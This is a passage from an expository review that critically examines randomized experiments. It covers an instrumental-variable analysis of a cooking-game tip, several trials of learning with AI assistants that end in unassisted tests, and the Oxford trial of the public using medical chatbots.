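Chance could explain most of the disagreement. Dividing by 0.18 magnifies the error in the speed comparison more than fivefold, and dividing by 0.08 more than twelvefold. The 95% range for steps saved per follower runs from about zero to 4.5 for payment, from about −3 to 3 for payment with the message, and from about −9 to 4 for the message alone. The last range is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in the 0.08. If following the tip saved everyone 1.5 steps, the expected gains would be 0.27 of a step for payment, 0.20 for payment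 with the message and 0.12 for the message alone. Each observed gain is within about 1.3 standard errors of the expected one.

The experiment was too small to reliably detect effects on speed. If each extra follower saves two steps, a trial of this size has only about a 40% chance of detecting payment's effect in a two-sided test. Raising that chance to the usual 80% would require more than 800 people per group for payment and around 4,200 for the social message.

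The ratios may also differ because the incentives changed the behaviour of different people. In *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved that, under certain assumptions, the ratio is the average effect among people whose behaviour is changed by the instrument (here, the incentive). Two instruments can therefore give different correct answers. One of their examples is the Vietnam draft lottery, which randomly assigned men priority for conscription. Researchers can use it to estimate the effect of military service on men who served only because they drew a low number, but not on men who would have volunteered anyway.

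In the kitchen, payment got doubters to try the tip for two rounds, and then stopped. Those who still followed the tip in the last round had probably found that it worked for them, so a large gain among them is plausible. The social message may have persuaded people to keep following the tip even when it wasn't working, particularly if the message stayed on the screen. These people could have done worse with the tip than without it, as at least one player in the main experiment did.

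Payment with the message raised compliance five points less than payment alone, which is harder to explain. The difference is little more than one standard error, so it may be due to chance. But if it is real, the message discouraged some people from following the tip, and that would undermine the whole calculation.

### Whether the assumptions hold in the kitchen

According to Imbens and Rubin in *Estimating Outcome Distributions for Compliers in Instrumental Variable Models*, the estimate requires random assignment of the instrument, an exclusion restriction, monotonicity and a stability assumption. Stability means that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's result and that the treatment has no hidden versions. The instrument must also change behaviour. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) points out that if these conditions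 fail, the result is just one group difference divided by another and can't be interpreted as an average effect on anyone.

Random assignment was sound at the start, but the analysis leaves out 24% of the people recruited. This share is much smaller than in the main experiment, but leaving these people out could still distort the results if an incentive affected who finished, for example by keeping people in the game for the money.

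Payment clearly changed behaviour, both alone and with the message. The evidence for the message alone is weaker. The message's true effect on compliance could be a rise of one percentage point or 16, and dividing the same 0.2-step slowdown by those figures gives a ratio of −20 or about −1.3. The curriculum gives no usable ratio because the denominator, the change in compliance, would be close to zero.

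Exclusion requires the incentive to affect speed only by changing whether people follow the tip. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, as Imbens and Angrist stress, and it is probably the least plausible assumption here. Players who had the server cook twice for money no longer had a financial reason to be quick in those rounds. Some may have practised less seriously, while others may have used the guaranteed pay to experiment. Either would affect their speed in the last round. People who would have followed the tip anyway were also paid, but the calculation treats them as unaffected. Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that exclusion is often likely to fail among such people, whose choice the incentive doesn't change.

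Payment also altered the earlier rounds. Someone who followed the tip twice for money and then gave it up counts as a non-follower in the last round, but has had two fewer rounds to practise another plan. The social message has a different problem: it names 34 steps as the best possible time, which might make people try harder whether or not they follow the tip. (The bonus scale may already have given this away.)

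Even small side effects can distort the estimated effect of following the tip. If payment made the average player 0.1 of a step faster for reasons unrelated to the tip, the estimate would increase by almost 0.6 of a step. The same side effect from the social message would increase it by 1.25 steps.

Measuring compliance as yes or no adds to the difficulty, because the server can cook any number of burgers. Some players in the main experiment took the tip as a nudge to use the server more. If an incentive leads such a player to have the server cook one burger instead of none, it may change the finishing time without changing recorded compliance. *Two Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* extends the method to treatments that come in degrees. The researchers would then use the number of burgers the server cooks.

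Monotonicity requires that the incentive never turn a follower into a non-follower. This is easy to believe in the lottery, since a man who would serve with a high number would surely also serve with a low one, but it is less obvious in the game. A player who would have started following the tip in the last round without payment might, if paid, have tried it in the first round, done badly and given up on it. Others may have disliked being told what the best players do.

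If that happens, the ratio can have the wrong sign. Suppose the social message persuades 16 people in 100 to follow the tip, which saves them one step each, and deters eight who would each have saved 4.5. Compliance rises by eight points, but the message saves 16 steps and adds 36, so the group takes 0.2 more steps per person on average. The ratio is −2.5, as in the experiment, even though the tip helps everybody who follows it.

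*Stability.* Players ran separate kitchens, so one player's tip could hardly affect another's time. Hidden versions of the treatment are a bigger concern, because players can follow the tip "server cooks twice" with a good schedule or a terrible one. In the best play, the server chops one burger and then immediately cooks two. If the server starts the second burger at step 25, it won't be cooked until step 37, already three steps after the best possible finish. Paying for compliance alone could easily produce more of the terrible schedules.

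Data can sometimes show that at least one of the exclusion and monotonicity assumptions is false, although Imbens and Angrist call them untestable. Suppose 5% of the tip-only group finished in 36 steps without following the tip. If payment only turns non-followers into followers, then, apart from chance, no more than 5% of the payment group should finish in 36 steps without following it. A higher share would mean that payment had changed how non-followers play, or had led some people not to follow the tip who otherwise would have. Miranda (2026) combines many such comparisons into tests that can distinguish a failure of exclusion from a failure of monotonicity, including when there are several instruments. Applying these tests to the kitchen would require each player's finishing time and compliance, not just the published averages.

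### Following the tip without knowing what to do next

The researchers think the results were weak because people can follow the tip without knowing how to adapt the rest of their play. They think not knowing how to adapt is also partly why people don't follow the tip in the first place. Some players' comments from the main experiment fit this explanation well. "I couldn't figure out how to incorporate it successfully," one wrote. Another followed the tip in two rounds, did badly in both and ignored it in the last.

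The explanation is plausible, but the incentive experiment isn't much evidence for it. Payment produced about the gain expected from ordinary followers. The result for payment with the message fits the explanation better, but it also fits an ordinary gain combined with some bad luck.

There is better evidence for the general mechanism in chess. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, object to the kitchen algorithm's assumption of perfect play and propose using the result that a person of the same skill would be likely to get:

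$$a^{*}=\arg\max_a Q^{\text{human}}(s,a)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad a^{*}=\arg\max_a Q^{*}(s,a)$$

To estimate $Q^{\text{human}}$, the researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games, with the player's rating as an input. They then had 20 club players play 600 games from positions in which one move had already been made for them. That move was either an ordinary human move, the move chosen by the chess engine Stockfish, or the move the model expected to work best for someone of their level. Because the move was already made, compliance was complete without paying the players to follow it.

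Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the model's move than after Stockfish's. The gap was more than 35 percentage points among the weakest players, while the strongest did equally well with either. So a correct move can leave a weaker player in a position they can't handle. But the researchers chose positions where they expected a gap of at least 20 points. In simulations from randomly chosen positions, the gap was a little over two points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for those rated 2400. The effect is real but not necessarily large in most positions, and the kitchen tip differed from this advice because it was not a single move.

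The kitchen researchers could look for the same mechanism in their existing records. If people who followed the tip because they were paid played perfectly as often as followers in the main experiment (about two in five), perfect scores would rise from 19% in the tip-only group to about 26% in the payment group. No rise would suggest that the extra followers lacked the rest of the plan. The researchers could also check whether paid followers lose most of their steps on scheduling mistakes around the server's cooking.

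A new trial could copy the chess design by having the game assign two burgers to the server in randomly chosen rounds and letting the player arrange everything else. This would remove the payment and the problem of who chooses to comply. A second trial could cross payment with instruction by giving players the tip alone, the tip with payment for following it, the tip with the order of the server's first three jobs, or all three. If players lack know-how, payment should save much more time with the instructions than without them.

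The chess simulations had a similar result. For players rated 800, the model's moves did better than Stockfish's when the adviser intervened on up to half of the moves, but Stockfish's did better when the adviser intervened more often. The best move becomes better advice when the adviser also supplies enough of the moves that follow. This may be difficult with written tips, because players in early pilots of the kitchen study couldn't put combinations of tips into practice.

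## School mathematics: practice with AI and exams without it

The kitchen tip stayed on screen throughout, so the only evidence that players had learned from it was indirect, through cross-compliance. Two of the same researchers, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, later helped run a trial in a Turkish high school in which students practised with AI and then sat an exam without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that students with a plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without one, but 17% lower in the exam. *PNAS* published the paper in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the trial in detail.

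### Three ways to practise

The trial ran in autumn 2023 in about 50 classes, from the ninth to the eleventh grade. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In every session, a teacher reviewed a topic and solved an example on the board, students practised on their own, and then they sat a closed-book exam. The groups differed only in what students could use while they practised:

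- Control group: course notes and the textbook, with no devices.
- GPT Base: the same materials, plus a laptop with a chat window running GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the model the problem and instructed it to help the student solve it.
- GPT Tutor: the same chat window, but the model also had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. The researchers instructed it to give hints and never the full solution.

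One problem is to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, which is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. A student who asked GPT Base for the answer would usually get one, though not always the right one. GPT Tutor would ask to see the student's work so far, and might then ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

The researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups, using a program that balanced the groups and made sure there were enough laptops. The school had already placed students in ordinary classes at random, so the groups should be alike apart from the chatbots. The main analysis covers 839 students. It leaves out honours classes, which the school doesn't fill at random, and students who didn't complete a background survey.

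Both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades. This gave everyone a reason to try in the exam, but it also rewarded students for copying a chatbot's answers during practice. If the practice had been ungraded, students might have copied less and been harmed less.

### Higher practice scores, lower exam scores

The table gives the control group's average scores out of 100. For the chatbot groups, it adds the estimated effect of the chatbot, adjusted for students' earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions.

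| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Practice marks alone would have given a school too favourable a view of both chatbots. Students with GPT Tutor had a 36-point advantage in practice but none in the exam, even though teachers had matched each exam problem to a very similar practice problem. Students with GPT Base had a 14-point advantage in practice and a five-point deficit in the exam. Both chatbots also narrowed the spread of marks during practice, a possible sign that they helped weaker students most, but there was no clear narrowing in the exam.

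The evidence that GPT Tutor did no harm is fairly precise, with a 95% range from about three points worse than the control group to two points better. The evidence that GPT Base did harm is less secure than the headline 17% loss suggests. That figure comes from the adjusted analysis, but the researchers had preregistered a simple comparison of averages, which gives a loss of 3.5 points, or 11%. They report a p-value of 0.003 for this smaller loss, with a margin of error about what one would get by treating every student's exam in every session as independent. The trial randomised classes, so the true margin is wider. With the standard error from the adjusted analysis, which allows for classes, a 3.5-point loss would not be statistically significant.

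The adjustment is reasonable, since earlier grades predict exam marks very well. The estimated loss also stays between four and seven points when Bastani and colleagues make other adjustments, or include honours classes or the students who skipped the survey. GPT Base probably lowered exam marks, but the trial gives only a rough estimate of how much.

### What the hint-giving version changed

Students used the two chatbots very differently. With GPT Base, most first messages either asked for the answer or just pasted in the question. With GPT Tutor, students sent more messages, and by the last session they most often opened with an attempted answer for the model to check. The chatbots were assigned at random, so they caused this difference in behaviour.

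GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways, by having the correct answers and by withholding them from students, so the trial can't show which difference mattered. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Students who used GPT Base may therefore have done worse in the exam because they had copied answers without thinking, or because they had learned something false from the chatbot.

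Bastani and colleagues favour the first explanation. GPT Base's reasoning errors on a practice problem clearly lowered practice marks, but the researchers found no significant effect on the matching exam problem. They conclude that students were using the chatbot as a "crutch". However, false answers, the second explanation, could account for about a third of the harm. The estimated exam loss is 3.5 points for problems that GPT Base always got right, and the remaining two points of the average loss come from problems on which it made mistakes. These figures are imprecise, and harder problems may differ from easier ones in other ways. A fourth group, with a chatbot that gave correct answers freely, would have settled which explanation was right.

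### What students thought they had learned

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. The GPT Base group's ratings were close to the control group's, although its marks were lower. Students in the GPT Tutor group rated their exam performance higher than control students rated theirs, and found the practice more useful, but their marks were no higher.

Students in both chatbot groups were also willing to give up more exam time for AI help, by about two minutes for GPT Base and nearly four for GPT Tutor. This may have been reasonable, because the practice scores suggest that the help would have raised their marks, but the students overestimated how much they could do without it. If a school surveyed its students about a chatbot, they would rate it favourably even though it had left them worse at mathematics.

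### Programmers learning a new library

Teenagers with graded homework are tempted to copy answers, and adults who program for a living had a similar problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned 26 to work with an AI assistant and 26 without one. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web. The assistant could write the complete solution on request. After up to 35 minutes on two programming tasks, everyone took a quiz without AI.

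Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, reports in its summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. Both this study and the Turkish one report a 17% drop, but the Turkish figure is a percentage of the control group's marks and amounts to five points out of 100. Here the drop is 17 points out of 100, or a quarter of the control group's score. The 95% range is wide, from roughly 4 to 30 points.

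The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance. The time limit probably made the measured difference smaller, though, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task and nobody in the AI group did.

The quiz gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had more practice at this, with a median of three errors to fix during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing errors. This is plausible, but they didn't preregister the breakdown by question type, and 52 people are too few for a reliable comparison on parts of a quiz. Unlike the Turkish students, the programmers who had AI seem to have noticed the effect on their learning, since they reported learning less than the control group did.

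In the first pilot, 35% of the control group used AI although they were supposed to work without it, and about 25% still did so after explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

They also used the recordings to sort the AI group by how people had used the assistant:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on tasks |
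|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The experiment randomised who had the assistant, but participants chose how to use it, so these results don't establish which way of using AI is best. The best score comes from only two people. The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the control group, but they chose to ask questions and may have been keener to learn than the average person in the control group. Their score therefore doesn't establish that asking for explanations removes the harm entirely.

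### How much a pretest can change the result

A larger set of trials shows that comparisons between types of user can be misleading. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people recruited online a series of fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant that had the solutions, and a control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

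Part of that gap comes from the exclusions. The researchers left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with an AI assistant could reach three by copying its answers. The researchers therefore excluded 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, so they compared the stronger members of the control group with nearly everyone in the AI group.

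The second experiment used a short pretest, before anyone had the assistant, to decide whom to exclude. Each group then lost about 12% of its members. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a gap of six percentage points instead of 16. That gap is still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) no longer is.

In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The 12% who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. The assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The pretest showed no significant difference between the types of user, presumably because three easy problems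 are too few to detect one. Such differences could also explain why people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers.

To test whether the way people use AI affects their learning, researchers have to randomise something that changes how they use it. The Turkish trial did this with two chatbots of different designs. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) randomly gave some people feedback on their own learning, a reward, or both while they practised fractions with an assistant. It found that the feedback made people rely on the assistant less. Participants knew from the start that they would have no assistant in the test. This avoids a problem in the trials by Liu and colleagues, where people paid a flat fee may have given up partly because they were annoyed at losing the assistant.

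### A trial in which AI improved later performance

The harm is not inevitable. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing in supervised computer rooms. After a five-question pretest, students had up to 35 minutes to learn about their topic and write an essay on it, and were randomly assigned to do so with or without access to AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and about a week later took another with new questions and wrote another essay on a new prompt.

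The control group's test scores rose from 31% to 56% over the first session, and students allowed to use AI gained 6.7 points more. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Both differences are statistically significant, though the true effect in either case could be smaller than one point. About two-thirds of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. Dividing 6.7 by that share, as with the payments in the kitchen game, gives a gain of ten points among students who used AI because they were allowed to.

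Students who had been allowed AI were also more likely to break the rules in the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain about two of the 6.7 points. Rule-breaking is less likely to explain the lead a week later.

The results for essays were different. When students could use AI, some handed in text that it had largely written, but overall quality rose only slightly. A week later, without AI, the same group wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question than the control group. Their ratings for overall quality were also higher, but that difference may be due to chance.

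The students' beliefs were more accurate than those of the students in Turkey. Students who had been allowed to use AI thought it had raised their score in the second test by 3.8 points, close to the measured 5.1. The control group expected a gain of 25 points.

One likely reason for the different results is the kind of work that AI replaced. Students in Turkey could have AI solve problems for them, which was the skill the exam tested. Those at Middlebury could use it for some of the writing, but their tests measured facts and concepts. The AI group spent a smaller share of its time writing and a larger share reading and searching, so AI may have freed time for learning the tested material. Time pressure also differed. The programmers were told to finish as fast as possible, whereas the undergraduates had little else to do in the room and spent as long on the task with AI as without it.

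These comparisons are between trials, so random assignment supports neither explanation. Contractor and Reyes warn that students who use AI to save time in ordinary life may learn less overall, even if they learn more per minute. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of millions of answers on a commercial mathematics platform, found that AI reduced both study time and how much students learned.

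Contractor and Reyes collected estimates from 13 randomised experiments that ended with an unassisted test and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 57th percentile. Many of those experiments tested AI systems designed to coach, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when people use a chatbot however they like.

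### Tests that separate learning from following

A trial needs several stages to show that people learned from AI advice and didn't just follow it. Both groups go through every stage, and only the practice differs.

| Stage | What it helps rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest without AI | One group was better from the start, or lost more of its weak members | Differences that the pretest is too short or too easy to detect |
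| Practice, with AI for one group | The AI had no effect later because nobody used it, or because it gave useless help | Whether better work came from the person or the AI |
| Immediate test without AI | The gain consists only of copied answers | Short-lived memory, tiredness or annoyance |
| Delayed test without AI | The difference fades within hours or days | Whether people remember answers or understand a method |
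| New problems without AI | People memorised particular answers | Whether the skill extends to other topics |

Random assignment makes a pretest less necessary, but the fraction trials show why one is still useful. Participants must take it before anyone sees the AI, and researchers should base exclusions on it, not on anything that happens later.

A delayed test can show whether a group learned less or forgot faster. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had programmed without AI scored 53% on a quiz straight afterwards, and students who had used it scored 41%. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the AI users had learned less to begin with but didn't forget faster. The Turkish trial and the study by Shen and Tamkin had no delayed test, so the disadvantage they found could in principle disappear or grow over time.

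A delayed test, like any unassisted test, needs a control group. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a study in which people's unaided judgement of new claims got worse over four weeks of conversations with an AI. Without a control group, the decline might have come from harder claims or from boredom.

Some new problems are closer to the practised ones than others. The Turkish exam used close relatives of the practice problems, which makes GPT Tutor's lack of any benefit more striking. At Middlebury the questions were new but the topic was the same. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), the most promising results came from students who had an AI tutor and also had to get three answers in a row right. But their gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant, and were mostly on material they had practised. None of the trials described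 here comes close to meeting the much higher standard set in *Verification Learning Theory*, which is a test on new claims about topics people haven't practised, taken months later and without the assistant.

### Whether performance without AI matters

If people will always have AI, an exam without it may test something they no longer need. Few people think it a disaster that calculators reduced the need for mental arithmetic, or that typing reduced the need for neat handwriting. On this view, the practice scores are the right measure, and both chatbots in the Turkish experiment succeeded.

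This is hard to accept for school exercises, because nobody needs the answers. A teacher asks for the equation of a line so that the student can do other things later. The teachers in Turkey had also written the solutions into GPT Tutor's instructions, so a high practice score with that tool doesn't show that the student and the AI could solve a new problem together.

The objection is stronger for programmers, whose employers do want the code. Shen and Tamkin partly concede it. They left code-writing out of their quiz because people can easily fix syntax mistakes with an AI or a web search. Instead, they tested whether people could read code, find errors and understand concepts. They argue that someone has to check what the AI writes, and that people who learn with AI may not acquire the skill to check it.

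Bastani and colleagues also rely on the need to check answers, and say that ChatGPT differs from a calculator because it is unreliable and covers a much wider range of intellectual skills. The argument from unreliability is somewhat weaker now. GPT-4 got half of a school's mathematics problems wrong in 2023, so it needed a competent user, but current models rarely fail at such problems. As errors become rarer, checking every answer is less worthwhile, though the remaining errors may also be harder to spot. The range of skills matters even when the AI is right, because a student who never learns algebra may be unable to follow the mathematics that builds on it, or to tell what to ask an AI for.

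The dispute is partly empirical, because being skilled without AI might also make people better at working with it. In Turkey, students with better earlier grades scored higher in practice sessions when they had a chatbot, so ability still mattered. But their grades weren't randomly assigned, and these students may also have been more diligent.

A trial could test this by randomising twice. Half the participants would learn with AI and half without. Everyone would then do a harder final task, half of each group with an AI that made some wrong suggestions. If learning without AI helped only the people who also worked without it at the end, the objection would be right about that kind of task. If it also helped people who had AI at the end, unassisted skill would be useful even to someone who always expects to have an assistant.

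## Medical chatbots tested on the public

People with a worrying symptom can use a chatbot while deciding what to do, whereas students in the school trials had to give up the AI before their exam. The first question is therefore whether people decide better with a chatbot than without one. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) When the researchers gave the models a whole medical case, the models nearly always named a relevant illness. People using the same models did so about a third of the time, less often than people who relied on their usual sources.

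### Ten cases and two questions

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- GPT-4o: the OpenAI model that the public was most likely to use (340 people).
- Llama 3: a model from Meta that other companies can adapt for medical products (343 people).
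- Command R+: a model from Cohere that searches the internet before it answers (314 people).
- Control group: whatever the person would normally use at home (301 people).

Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios, imagining that the events were happening to them. The researchers collected answers until each group had given 600. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Every scenario also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, including details irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

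For the first question, people chose which healthcare service they needed: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care. For the second question, people had to name every medical condition relevant to their choice. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, had each listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers pooled their lists. An answer counted as right if it contained at least one condition from the pooled list.

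| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's percentages come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. Bean and colleagues instead report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. With 47% of the control group naming one, that works out to about 33 or 34% of chatbot users overall.

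All three chatbot groups did significantly worse than the control group, whose lead of at least 12.5 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points if every answer is independent. Most people gave two answers, so the true margin is wider, but it would be only about eight points even if each person's answers were always both right or both wrong.

For the level of care, the reported test statistics imply that no chatbot group differed from the control group by more than about two percentage points. The margin of error is nearly six points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The chatbots could have helped only a little here, because the models' own choices were often wrong. A person who always copied Llama 3's choice would have been right 49% of the time, only about six points more often than the control group.

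All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that chatbot users judged the cases more urgent than the control group did, although one might have expected cautious chatbots to send too many people to hospital.

### Where the right answers went missing

The researchers searched the conversations for illnesses that the chatbots had named. GPT-4o named a relevant one in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average was 69%, 26 percentage points below the 94.9% that the models had averaged when tested alone. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant illness, a further drop of at least 34 points. At least about half the people whose chatbot named a relevant illness therefore left it out of their answer.

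*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Google's health chatbots, attributes the drop in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or misleading information from users. But better information from users could have reduced only the first loss, and the second was larger.

To study the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the chatbot needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did. Nine in 30 is close to the share of all conversations in which no relevant illness came up, but the sample is too small to show that the same conversations account for both figures.

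The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, it gave too much weight to one unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain.

Users then had to choose among the suggestions. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were on the doctors' list. Users put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were on the list. They would have done almost as well by picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions. One participant wrote, to explain a choice, that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

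These figures make users look slightly worse than they were. The search counted any condition the chatbot named, including one it might have called unlikely, so someone who left out a relevant condition may have been following the chatbot's advice. The scoring also favours the models when they answer alone. A model that lists five conditions when asked for all relevant ones has five chances to be right, while the average participant had little more than one. The comparison between chatbot users and the control group is fairer because both groups filled in the same form.

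### A headache with a missing detail

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache. The right diagnosis is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours.

One participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but didn't mention that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o recommended lying down in a dark room, which is sensible advice for a migraine. Anyone who followed it would have chosen self-care, at the opposite end of the scale from an ambulance, and would probably have named migraine as the cause. Another participant described the same symptoms but added that the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care.

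The first participant left out how quickly the headache began, but had no way of knowing that this mattered more than the other symptoms. GPT-4o could have asked, as a doctor would. Even without that detail, it had good reason to recommend urgent help, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, another emergency.

Bean and colleagues give "suddenly" as an example of a word that changed a chatbot's answer dramatically. The word may have caused the change, but a chatbot can also give different answers to the same message. The researchers would have to send each message many times to isolate the word's effect.

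The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a similar failure. A user asked about stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The user hadn't said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came back, details that might have pointed to gallstones. Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, told the newspaper that users shouldn't have to write the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions.

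Some users recovered from a chatbot's mistake. In a case of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

### Why exam questions did not predict the result

Developers often cite scores on medical licensing exams as evidence that a model knows medicine. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used collection of such exam questions, that mentioned the illnesses in the study's scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about an illness while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

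An exam question leaves out most of the difficult work in the trial. Its author has already selected the important symptoms, put them in medical language and supplied a list of possible answers. The model doesn't have to find out how a headache began, and nobody has to act on what it says. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing stage the "preformulation gap". Much of a doctor's skill lies in getting the patient's own account. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from that account and the referral letter matched the final one in 66 cases.

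The exam scores also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard, but this is much weaker evidence against exams than the gap between exam scores and users' results. The researchers had only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage. With six questions, a model's score could easily be 30 points too high or too low, and errors that large would hide a moderate relationship.

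### Why simulated patients did not predict it either

Having a second AI system play the patient is a cheaper alternative to a trial. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o each scenario and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms. The simulated patient consulted one of the three chatbots, then answered the two questions. The researchers ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of chatbot and scenario.

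The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human participants on both. The simulation showed part of the problem, since the models alone scored 94.9% on naming conditions. A developer who saw that drop would have had reason to worry, but would still have expected people using chatbots to do better than the control group's 47%.

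The simulation was also poor at identifying the hard scenarios. The researchers fitted a straight line for each chatbot:

$$\text{people's accuracy}=a+b\times\text{simulated patients' accuracy}$$

If $b$ is 1, a scenario that is ten points easier for simulated patients is also ten points easier for people. A value of 0 means that the simulation doesn't help predict which scenarios people find easier. For naming a condition, the estimates were −0.01 for GPT-4o, −0.17 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for Command R+, with margins of error between 0.29 and 0.51 that rule out values close to 1.

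For the level of care, the estimates were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20. These may slightly understate the simulation's accuracy. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients were either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Human results were less extreme, so $b$ would have been below 1 even if the simulation had ranked the scenarios correctly by difficulty.

The all-or-nothing results suggest that the simulation failed partly because its patients were too alike. One model, GPT-4o, played them all, so they read and described the scenario in much the same way. Human participants left out different things, asked leading questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" or withheld information to test the chatbot. GPT-4o probably also picked out the important symptoms more reliably than most people, even though it was told it had no medical knowledge.

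More varied simulated patients might do better. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) presents the same illness through an informative patient and a misleading one. In its example, the model asks the informative patient the right questions and diagnoses heart failure, but gives the misleading patient a wrong or vague diagnosis. This shows that a patient's manner can change the result, but only real conversations can show how common each manner is. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a method for comparing simulated users with real ones before researchers rely on them.

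### What a control group with a search engine shows

Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The trial therefore compared using one of these chatbots with using people's normal sources, which was the right comparison for someone in Britain choosing between them in 2024.

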